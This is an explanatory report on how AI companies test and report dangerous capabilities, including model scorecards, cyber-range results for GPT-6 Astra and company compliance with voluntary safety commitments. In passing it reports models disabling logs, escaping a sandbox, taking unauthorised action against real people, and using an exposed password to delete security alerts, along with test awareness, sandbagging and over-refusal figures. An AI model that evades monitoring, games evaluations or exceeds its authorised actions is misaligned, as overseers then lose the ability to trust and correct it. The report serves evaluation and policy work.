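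Refusals can also distort a score. GPT-5.2-thinking fully or partly refused 30 per cent of the questions on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which made it look less capable than comparable models. Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of the questions and gets 60 per cent of the rest right. Its raw score is 42 per cent, but it would score 72 per cent if refusals counted as successes, which is how OpenAI treats them when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The model's true ability is probably between the two, and using the higher figure is safer.

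### A one-page scorecard

Suppose that Alder keeps its promise and delays its model until the filters are good enough. Its scorecard might then look like this:

| Field | Alder-5, released 20 March |
|---|---|
| **Version** | Capability tests used a helpful-only snapshot from 10 February. Filter tests used the released version. The two scored within one point of each other on 200 ordinary science questions. |
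| **Threats** | A science graduate trying to make a known pathogen; a criminal group attacking a company network. Alder did not assess nuclear or radiological risks. |
| **Tests** | *Laboratory*: 120 unpublished short-answer questions about failed experiments. Two biologists graded each answer without knowing who wrote it. *Network*: 100 attempts on one simulated network. |
| **Elicitation** | Highest reasoning setting, web search, standard tools, at least 24 hours for each network attempt. Testers tried five prompts on practice questions and kept the best. |
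| **Comparisons** | *Laboratory*: 30 science graduates averaged 14%, 20 PhD biologists 33%, Alder-4 29%. *Network*: Alder-4 succeeded 22 times in 100. Alder did not pay for a human comparison. |
| **Results** | *Laboratory*: 49 of 120, or 41% (95% interval 32–50%). *Network*: 70 of 100 (60–79%). |
| **Decision** | Alder set both rules before testing. *Laboratory*: crossed unless the whole interval is below the biologists' average. *Network*: crossed at 35. The model crossed both. One reviewer objected that the laboratory questions were too narrow. |
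| **Safeguards** | The first filters stopped 485 of 500 secret dangerous requests (97%), so Alder delayed the release by three weeks. The improved filters stopped 496 of a fresh 500 (99.2%) and wrongly blocked 11 of 1,000 harmless requests. |
| **Outside tester** | Rowan Testing wrote the secret requests and ran the network test. It had two weeks with each version and a fixed fee, and can publish without Alder's consent. |
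| **Known failures** | In 3 of 40,000 in-house sessions, the model switched off a log that was slowing it down. Alder has not found the cause. |
| **Test awareness** | The model mentioned a possible test in 12 of the 100 network attempts. It succeeded in 9 of those and in 61 of the other 88. |
| **Withheld** | Pathogen names and all but one laboratory question. Rowan has read them and confirms that this card describes the test fairly. |

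Alder promised filters that stop at least 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and the measured rate of 99.2 per cent on its card meets that. But 4 misses in 500 requests are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.8 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, Alder would have needed about 300 requests without a single miss. A critic could therefore argue that the evidence did not yet justify releasing the filters. The critic could not make this argument if the card said only "99 per cent effective".

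The laboratory result is less certain than it looks, because the lower end of the interval is just below the biologists' average. Under Alder's rule, that doubt is a reason for safeguards. The test-awareness figures are mildly reassuring, since the model succeeded about as often when it mentioned a test (75 per cent) as when it did not (69 per cent). Twelve attempts are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

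### How recent cards compare

The table below compares Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Google's card, it relies on the Future of Life Institute's description in its comparison of 2025 cards. The table omits cyber tests. All three companies have since released newer models, so the table is a better guide to how they report than to how dangerous their current models are. Entries from other cards include the model's name.

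| Field | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version tested** | Final snapshot for tests on new weapons; an earlier helpful-only one for several others | For GPT-5, final tests used the released version | No such statement recorded |
| **Threats** | Known and new biological and chemical weapons, misalignment, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, self-improvement | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research, deceptive alignment |
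| **Test size** | Two long virology tasks; 10 pathogens in a screening test; 1,000 virus-shell sequences | 108, 350 and 156 questions in three biology tests | Named question sets; five research tasks, with two more left out for security reasons |
| **Elicitation** | Time, tools and text allowances; eight attempts per model on two tests | Refusals count as successes in threshold decisions | Software setup described for the research tasks |
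| **Comparisons** | 57 people on the RNA task; experts; earlier Claude models | 19 and 12 PhD scientists on two tests; earlier GPT models | People, experts and other models |
| **Decision** | Treated as past the known-weapons threshold, not past the new-weapons one | Treated as High for biology, like earlier GPT-5 models | Below its weapons threshold and the early-warning level |
| **Failures and test awareness** | A sandbox escape during outside testing; sections on grader awareness and deliberate underperformance | For GPT-6 Astra, limits due to test awareness | Tests of stealth and situational awareness; methods in a separate paper |

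Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 has the most detail, but its account of the versions tested is confusing. The summary of its risk findings states that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot. The biology part, however, says that several scores came from the earlier helpful-only version, and that this version may have exaggerated the model's weaknesses. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic also had to correct the model's name on figures in three sections. It listed the corrections in a dated changelog, which every card should have.

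Detailed results are often valuable. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero, a disagreement that a median would have hidden. In another exercise, five PhD biologists worked with AI specialists on defending crops against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the microbiologists' lack of plant expertise.

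The weakest part of the card is the link from this evidence to the threshold decision. Anthropic gives reasons for judging that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace a leading weapons specialist, including its lack of original ideas and its overoptimistic plans, but does not say what result would have changed that judgment. The card for Mythos 5.2 has the same problem. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

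Anthropic could name in advance a combination of results that would show a model had passed the threshold. It could fairly object to relying on a single number, since it regards its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. No plan produced with Mythos 5.2 or earlier models had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could, for example, promise to treat the next model as past the threshold if any plan scored 7 and two independent experts judged that the model had supplied the main idea.

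OpenAI's biology section is easier to use because it gives the size of most of its tests, the qualifications of the scientists in its comparison groups and a rule for handling refusals. Its conclusion is less informative. OpenAI simply treats the model as High, as it did the rest of the GPT-5 series. That is reasonable once the safeguards are in place, but readers learn little about how far past the threshold the model is.

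A model scorecard should report how often a model was flagged for misbehaviour next to any finding on how easily its misbehaviour can be detected. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI also reported that Astra's "monitorability" was lower than Sol's, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by watching the model. Astra may well behave better, but some of the fall in flags could come from problems that the monitors missed.

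Google's card covered more kinds of weapon than Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 cards, but in less depth. For biological and chemical risks, the institute cites 12 pages of Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, five of OpenAI's for GPT-5 and three of Google's. Google published the methods for its deceptive-alignment tests in a separate paper. STREAM would give no credit for that, because someone reading only the card cannot tell how Google ran the tests.

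### Short cards or long ones

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a regular reviewer of system cards admits skipping parts of a 319-page card. A legislator or a hospital choosing a model will read far less. Shorter cards, however, leave out information. A reviewer in *GPT-5.6* calls OpenAI's card for that model a light read and finds that it lacks many things Anthropic reports.

The argument for a short card with fixed fields is that readers could compare companies and notice when a field is left blank. At present, results can be hard to compare even when companies use the same test. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used virology questions from SecureBio, but Google used a version with a single correct choice, which changes the difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI both give the experts' score as 22.1 per cent, but Anthropic calls it an average and OpenAI calls it a median. With a standard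 form, the companies would have to agree on which it is.

Standardising tests is risky because they go out of date. Recent Claude models beat the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run them on Mythos 5.1. If a regulator had required those tests, the model's card would contain a row of nearly perfect, uninformative scores. Companies might also train their models to do well on any required test. It therefore seems better to standardise the scorecard's fields and let the tests change, with old and new tests both run on one generation of models so that readers can relate the old scores to the new.

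Companies can publish a one-page table and a long report together. The table should come first, with page references to the detail behind each entry. This would add little work, since a company has to know these facts to run the tests. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. They also supply a three-page template.

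### Openness and attackers

Some details are dangerous to publish. A biology question with its model answer might teach someone a step towards making a weapon, and an example of a successful jailbreak shows others how to write the next one. But an attacker gains nothing from most of the fields, such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the model version or the width of a confidence interval.

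Weaknesses are harder to disclose, because an announcement that a model refuses only 66 per cent of dangerous requests could attract people who want to make such requests. The company should fix the weakness first if it can, then publish both the old and the new rates, as Alder did. If it cannot, it has a reason to delay the release. Hiding the number would protect the company's reputation more than the public, because attackers can find the weakness by testing the model themselves.

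When details must stay secret, STREAM recommends that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the card. Companies already share many such details with these institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which also argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts improve the tests. A sample question can still help when redacted, as in STREAM's example, which blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows the form of the task and notes that the question is about average in difficulty.

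Anthropic proposed that companies briefly identify and justify each redaction, as California now requires. The justification matters because some redactions don't protect the public. When Anthropic decided in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the automated-research threshold, it relied partly on internal measures of the pace of its research. It had removed many of these measures from the public version of its August Risk Report because it considered them sensitive. Competitors might learn from them, but it is hard to see how they would help someone build a weapon. METR's outside testing produced findings consistent with Anthropic's low-risk assessment. The card would be even more useful if it included a statement from METR on whether it had read the redacted measures and agreed with Anthropic's interpretation.

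## How should cyber risk be assessed and reported?

Deciding what to keep secret is harder for cyber tests than for most others, because defenders need much of the same information as attackers. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do things its makers never intended, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability the software's makers don't yet know about. A model's test score for finding zero-days is the same whether it helps a hospital's software supplier fix its product or helps a criminal break into the hospital.

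*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) describes the leading companies' shared approach. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Because the report records what members do and where they agree, it is more useful for understanding current practice than for judging whether that practice is good enough.

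### From attackers to a decision

An assessment starts with who might attack, what they want and what they can already do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests working back from the worst outcomes, using past attacks such as NotPetya, malicious software that spread through company networks around the world in 2017. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names three such outcomes: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI also assesses harm the model might do on its own, without a malicious user.

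Assessors then look for the steps that hold attackers back today, which the Forum calls bottlenecks. Suppose Alder considers a criminal gang that wants to shut down a hospital group until it pays. The job would take the gang 30 weeks of skilled work: 2 to plan, 16 to find a zero-day and turn it into an exploit, 8 to spread through the network and 4 to stay unnoticed. A model that made one step ten times faster would have very different effects depending on the step:

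$$\text{planning: } 30 - 1.8 = 28.2 \text{ weeks}, \qquad \text{zero-day: } 30 - 14.4 = 15.6 \text{ weeks}$$

Alder should therefore put most of its testing effort into measuring how well its next model finds and exploits flaws. If the model removes that bottleneck, spreading through the network becomes the longest step, and Alder has to revise the analysis.

The Forum lists five abilities to test: helping to plan an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a network, and attacking a well-protected target from start to finish without help. Each ability matters if the model is significantly better at it than the other tools an attacker could get.

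Those other tools are improving quickly. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, reported that two recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It still seems fairer to compare a new model with what attackers have on the day of its release. A company could argue that its model adds little because attackers will soon have something similar for free, but defenders can repair a lot of software in half a year.

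Testers next check the safeguards by sending some requests that the model should refuse, some that it should answer cautiously, and some that it should simply help with. They repeat the tests with jailbreaks and over long conversations. Cyber misuse is hard to catch one request at a time, because a user can split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. The Forum therefore recommends testing the safeguards together as well as separately.

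OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison needs care because, as OpenAI explains in its system card, the attack prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from systems trained to defeat its older models, which makes those models look worse. The tests also leave out the product's separate protective filters, so they measure only one layer of the defence.

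Finally, the company decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Forum's members agree that no single test can settle this, and that nobody yet knows which combination of results would be enough. Many of their thresholds depend on whether the model's help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that these words leave room for judgement.

### What each kind of test misses

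| Test | What happens | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge questions** | The model answers questions about security | Whether it knows the field | Whether it can act on what it knows |
| **Puzzle challenges** ("capture the flag") | The model finds hidden data in an isolated system | Separate technical skills | Planning a whole attack; published solutions may be in the training data |
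| **Vulnerability tests** | The model finds flaws in real software, or writes exploits for known ones | A scarce skill behind many serious attacks | Whether it could use the exploit in a longer operation |
| **Cyber ranges** | The model attacks a simulated network | Whether it can link many steps | Usually, people defending the network and the clutter of a real one |
| **Controlled trials** | People try tasks with and without the model | How much it helps a human | What it could do alone |

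Puzzles were the standard test for years. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the UK institute stopped adapting public puzzles and began building its own ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. OpenAI has since retired its puzzle set and a benchmark of flaws in web applications because its models were close to the maximum score on both.

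Vulnerability tests can also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs websites' code. OpenAI suspects that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the cutoff date for Astra's training data. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online commentary, puts the model's score on that version at 39.0 per cent.

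The fall from 100 to 39 probably doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised. ExploitBench gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts takes complete control of the program, and partial marks for getting part of the way. OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of taking complete control, which is a harder standard. The lower score also obscures a more alarming result. While attempting the new version, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had put in the test.

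Scoring rules matter for ranges as well. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on 15 range scenarios, it gave the model 16 attempts at each and counted a single success as a pass. A model that would solve a scenario only 5 per cent of the time still has a better-than-even chance of passing:

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15. Readers can learn from this what the model could do at least once, but much less about how reliably it could do it.

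#### Missing defenders

Most cyber ranges have no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute warned of this in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called The Last Ones. The Institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside, and that real networks might be harder to attack.

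How much harder depends on a skill that seems to have improved very little. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, runs short challenges in three areas. Its results for three OpenAI models, from OpenAI and from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, were as follows:

| Average success rate | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacking networks** | 86% | 94% | 100% |
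| **Finding and exploiting flaws** | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| **Evading detection** | 53% | 51% | 52% |

Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on only part of the set, so the first column is a rough comparison. Still, two skills reached the top of the scale while evasion stayed at the same level. A range without defenders tests the skills that have improved most but hardly tests evasion, so its results could exaggerate how fast the danger to well-monitored networks is growing.

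#### Safeguards off

Testers usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The AI Security Institute also allows internet access in some tests, because a capable human attacker would have it. Testing without filters is the right way to measure what a model can do, since a thief who steals the weights, or a user who finds a good jailbreak, will not face them. But it does not measure what an ordinary customer can do. A company needs results with and without the filters, and a reader who sees only one should know which it is.

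Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. During one routine evaluation, AI agents at the institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Computing time and cheating can also change a score a great deal. Models usually succeed more often when they have more computing time. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The institute has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In one OpenAI range, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a password that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts. Real companies also leave passwords exposed, so this success was useful evidence about risk even though it was worthless as a test score. A good report would exclude such runs from the score and describe them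 separately.

### The three companies' thresholds

Nearly all the Forum's members worry about both models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and models that carry out attacks by themselves. Their wording differs more than this summary suggests. The thresholds in the table are paraphrases of those the Forum published in February 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
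|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold in February** | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | *High*: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. *Critical*: creates zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
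| **Position now** | No cyber threshold in version 3.4 of its policy | Same two levels; GPT-6 Astra rated Critical | Version 3.1 added a lower tier of tracked levels |
| **Cyber tests reported** | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025): puzzles and a range | GPT-6 Astra (2026): vulnerability tests, analysis of programs without their source code, attacks on real software, outside testing | Gemini 3 Pro (2025): puzzles |

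The last row shows how much the kinds of test vary, but not which company tests most thoroughly today. It compares older Anthropic and Google models with a current OpenAI one, and the Anthropic and Google entries come from the Forum's list of published tests, which is not comprehensive.

Google's threshold is the hardest to check from a scorecard because "expected harm" depends on how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, neither of which a model test can measure. OpenAI's levels describe things that experts can watch a model do, but people could still disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "hardened", OpenAI's term for well-protected targets. Frameworks also include little about highly skilled attackers such as state hacking teams. The Forum suggests that these groups may gain less from AI at first, though they could do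 the most damage.

### OpenAI's ratings, from High to Critical

OpenAI first applied its High cyber safeguards in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a launch that also led to a legal dispute. The company had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm, and found that each had required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It used one test for each of these skills, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

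OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability because it could no longer rule this out. It did not conclude that the model had reached that level, because it considered the three tests necessary but not sufficient. The precaution was sensible because the evidence was thin on both sides. On the test of consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent, while GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough, scored 87. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models were only about three attempts apart out of 102, which could easily be chance. The share of cyber range scenarios solved rose more clearly, from 53 to 80 per cent, but the new model solved none of a harder set of long attack scenarios run by Irregular.

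Six months later, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the next level up, Critical. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

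The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised for safety without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The specialists then realised this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

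Outside testing was less conclusive. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, and that its attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. However, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", since the Forum found little agreement on what counts as good security. It is also unclear whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems. But a model has to meet only one of the two conditions to be rated Critical, and waiting for indisputable evidence would have defeated the purpose of a safety threshold.

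OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating, with stronger refusals, live monitoring for unauthorised actions, and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The monitoring drew on experience with the Hugging Face incident. The public can read a summary of the safeguards, but OpenAI withheld the fuller internal report on which its leadership based its decision, because some details could help attackers.

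### The UK's hardest range

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a test directly relevant to OpenAI's rating. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones. Its designers planted no way in, so the model had to find one they did not know about.

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute therefore refers to success in "every completed run". GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

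Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. The test also favoured the attacker, because the AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers had intended. The full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards active, as they are in the public product.

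It would be a mistake to dismiss the result for these reasons, largely because of the price. Suppose active defenders would stop 49 attempts out of 50. An attacker who kept trying, at $168 a time, would pay about $8,400 for each success:

$$50 \times \$168 = \$8{,}400$$

That is still little money for control of a company's network. But the figure would be much too low if failed attempts warned the target or helped the police find the attacker, and no one has measured how often this would happen. The cost might also be higher without the head start.

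Models' cyber capabilities have also advanced quickly. In April, only one model had ever finished The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 then became the second, completing its 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By December, two models were reliably beating a much better-protected network. The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

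### Where the law is narrower

The three state laws count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision, which is what Zero Energy tests. They do not require a company to consider the results of a controlled trial measuring how much a model helps a human attacker.

The boundary is also awkward in practice. If a criminal gives Alder's model a goal and leaves it to run unattended, the state definition probably covers the attack, provided the damage is large enough. If the criminal instead reads each result and chooses the next target, the definition probably doesn't cover the attack, even though the victims suffer the same harm. People working with a model may well be more dangerous than the model alone, at least until models are reliable enough to need no help.

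The EU's Code covers cyberattacks whether or not a person directs them. In the United States, only the companies' voluntary frameworks cover attacks that a person directs, and a company can drop that coverage. A simple amendment could add expert help with a cyberattack to the clause that covers expert help with weapons.

### The government's secret test rules

The US government can also learn about these abilities through voluntary cyber reviews of frontier models, which an executive order set up in June 2026. The government kept the rules for the tests secret, which has caused a dispute.

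There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. Older vulnerability tests became less useful because models had seen the answers, and a company that knew the tasks could prepare for them. It might even want its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, since a low score could spare it some expensive safeguards. Foreign hackers could also learn from a list of targets which systems worry US officials most.

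The objection to secrecy is stronger when the rules for a review are secret. If outsiders don't know what officials count as a dangerous result, they learn almost nothing from a company's announcement that the government has reviewed its model. The model might have spent a week attacking a well-protected network or an afternoon solving puzzles. Researchers can't point out a weak test, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies alike. If a company declines a voluntary review, its customers won't know what kind of scrutiny it avoided.

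The government could publish which attackers it has in mind, the types of test it runs, the test conditions and the level of ability that would cause concern, while keeping the tasks and targets secret, much as exam boards publish the syllabus but not the questions. The UK institute already publishes the main conditions of its range tests, including the mistakes that made the attack easier. Some officials may worry that publishing a threshold would help companies aim just below it. That is a real drawback, but secret thresholds have the same weakness if companies learn them through repeated reviews, and then only the public would not know them.

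### What to publish and what to hold back

Alder's scorecard reported that its model took over a simulated network in 70 of 100 attempts, and gave the tools and time allowed. A cyber specialist would still want to know where the model started, whether anyone was defending the network and what happened with the filters on. A better entry might read:

In late February, Alder-5 took over a simulated company network in 70 of 100 attempts, starting from an ordinary employee's account. The filters were off, nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The median attempt cost $240. Reviewers read all 70 successes and found no cheating. When three security staff defended the network, the model succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts. With the filters on and no defenders, it succeeded in 1 of 100.

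The entry separates what the model can do from what a customer can do with it, and it gives a rough idea of how much defenders help. None of it would teach anyone to attack a network. Other information needs a smaller audience:

| Information | Who should get it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Threats in outline, thresholds, test conditions, scores, costs and the final decision | The public | Outsiders need them to judge the company's conclusion, and attackers learn little |
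| Overall failure rates of the safeguards | The public, after the company has tried to fix serious weaknesses | Customers and critics can see whether protection is improving |
| Full records of successful attacks | Government testers | They can check for cheating, but the records may contain usable methods |
| Working jailbreaks and the details of how monitors spot misuse | Government testers | Publishing them would help people get round the protections |
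| Details of unrepaired flaws | The software's maintainers first, then government if critical systems depend on the software | The maintainers can repair them |

The last row is the most contentious. A government that receives an unfixed flaw could use it for spying or have it stolen, so it should not automatically get every flaw a company finds. But it may be the only body that can warn power companies and hospitals in time. OpenAI sent the flaws Astra found in the browser and operating system to the software's maintainers, with suggested fixes, and withheld the product names. OpenAI could publish more once most users have installed the fixes.

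Every cyber entry also needs a date and a plan for retesting. The UK institute measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that models complete reliably. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the best models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months:

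$$2^{6/4.7} \approx 2.4$$

Newer models have since exceeded that trend. An older model does not improve at this speed, although better tools may get more out of it. But a claim that a model adds little to what attackers already have, or that a network resists the best available AI, could be out of date within a few months.

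## How well did companies keep their voluntary promises?

A company can fall short of a voluntary promise without breaking it. Suppose Alder promises to release a model only if its filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests. It breaks that promise if it releases a model whose filters stop 97 per cent. If it first lowers the figure to 95, it has only revised the promise, and a promise of "appropriate" filters would have been too vague to break. Critics tend to call all three cases backsliding, but a penalty like California's would apply only if Alder kept the 99 per cent rule in writing and ignored it.

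### The White House commitments

The broadest check so far covers the White House commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies made eight commitments, including to attack their own models to find dangers, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publicly report what their models can and cannot do.

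Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. For each indicator, a company scored one point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

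OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13, and the average was 53. The order of the top three means little, because each is one indicator from the next (25, 24 and 23 out of 30) and the scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of the scores.

The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, which leaves one each for Amazon and Google if the average is the 17 per cent that the paper's abstract gives:

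$$\frac{(3 \times 2) + (2 \times 1)}{16 \times 3} = \frac{8}{48} \approx 17\%$$

The 17 per cent figure is better evidence of how little the public could verify than of how well companies kept their promise. They promised to protect the weights, not to publish how they did so, and a company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. The need for secrecy only partly excuses the lack of disclosure, because at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators. The others could probably have disclosed something without helping anyone steal the weights.

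The scoring can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent for marking AI-made sound and images, the highest average for any commitment, partly because those that make no such models got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to credit any constructive step because the commitments were too vague for them to judge how much was enough.

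The scoring method is fairest on public reporting. This was the only commitment that promised publication, so a company that published nothing did fail to keep it. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. But OpenAI, the top scorer overall, missed two of the seven reporting indicators, those on limitations and appropriate uses.

The study can't show whether the pledge changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and those that signed in September averaged 45, but the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They suggest that companies should report, six months after making such a pledge, what they did for each part of it, a check that the White House did not set up.

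### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices, whether or not the companies promised them. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

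The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, up to 3 June 2026. They relied mostly on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | C+ | C+ | C+ |
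| **Current harms** | B- | C | C |
| **Safety frameworks** | B- | C+ | C |
| **Existential safety** (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) | D+ | D+ | D |
| **Governance and accountability** | B | C | C- |
| **Information sharing** | B+ | B- | B- |
| **Overall** (out of 4.3) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

The experts graded all three companies highest on sharing information and lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for the most serious risks. Small differences in the overall letter grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that counts as a C+, and the index gives the company a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

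Wang and colleagues point out that all scoring exercises of this kind are limited by how little outsiders can see inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are true, and that it could not grade the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it. It also acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgments.

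The grades also call for caution because the institute keeps individual graders' scores confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could therefore publish everything about its models and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about the ban.

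The index does help identify one clear kind of broken promise. Mistral of France and Z.ai of China (then called Zhipu) both signed the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework by early 2025, but according to the institute, neither had done so by June 2026. Judging this doesn't require a panel of experts, because the pledge specified a document and a date.

### Late and missing model reports

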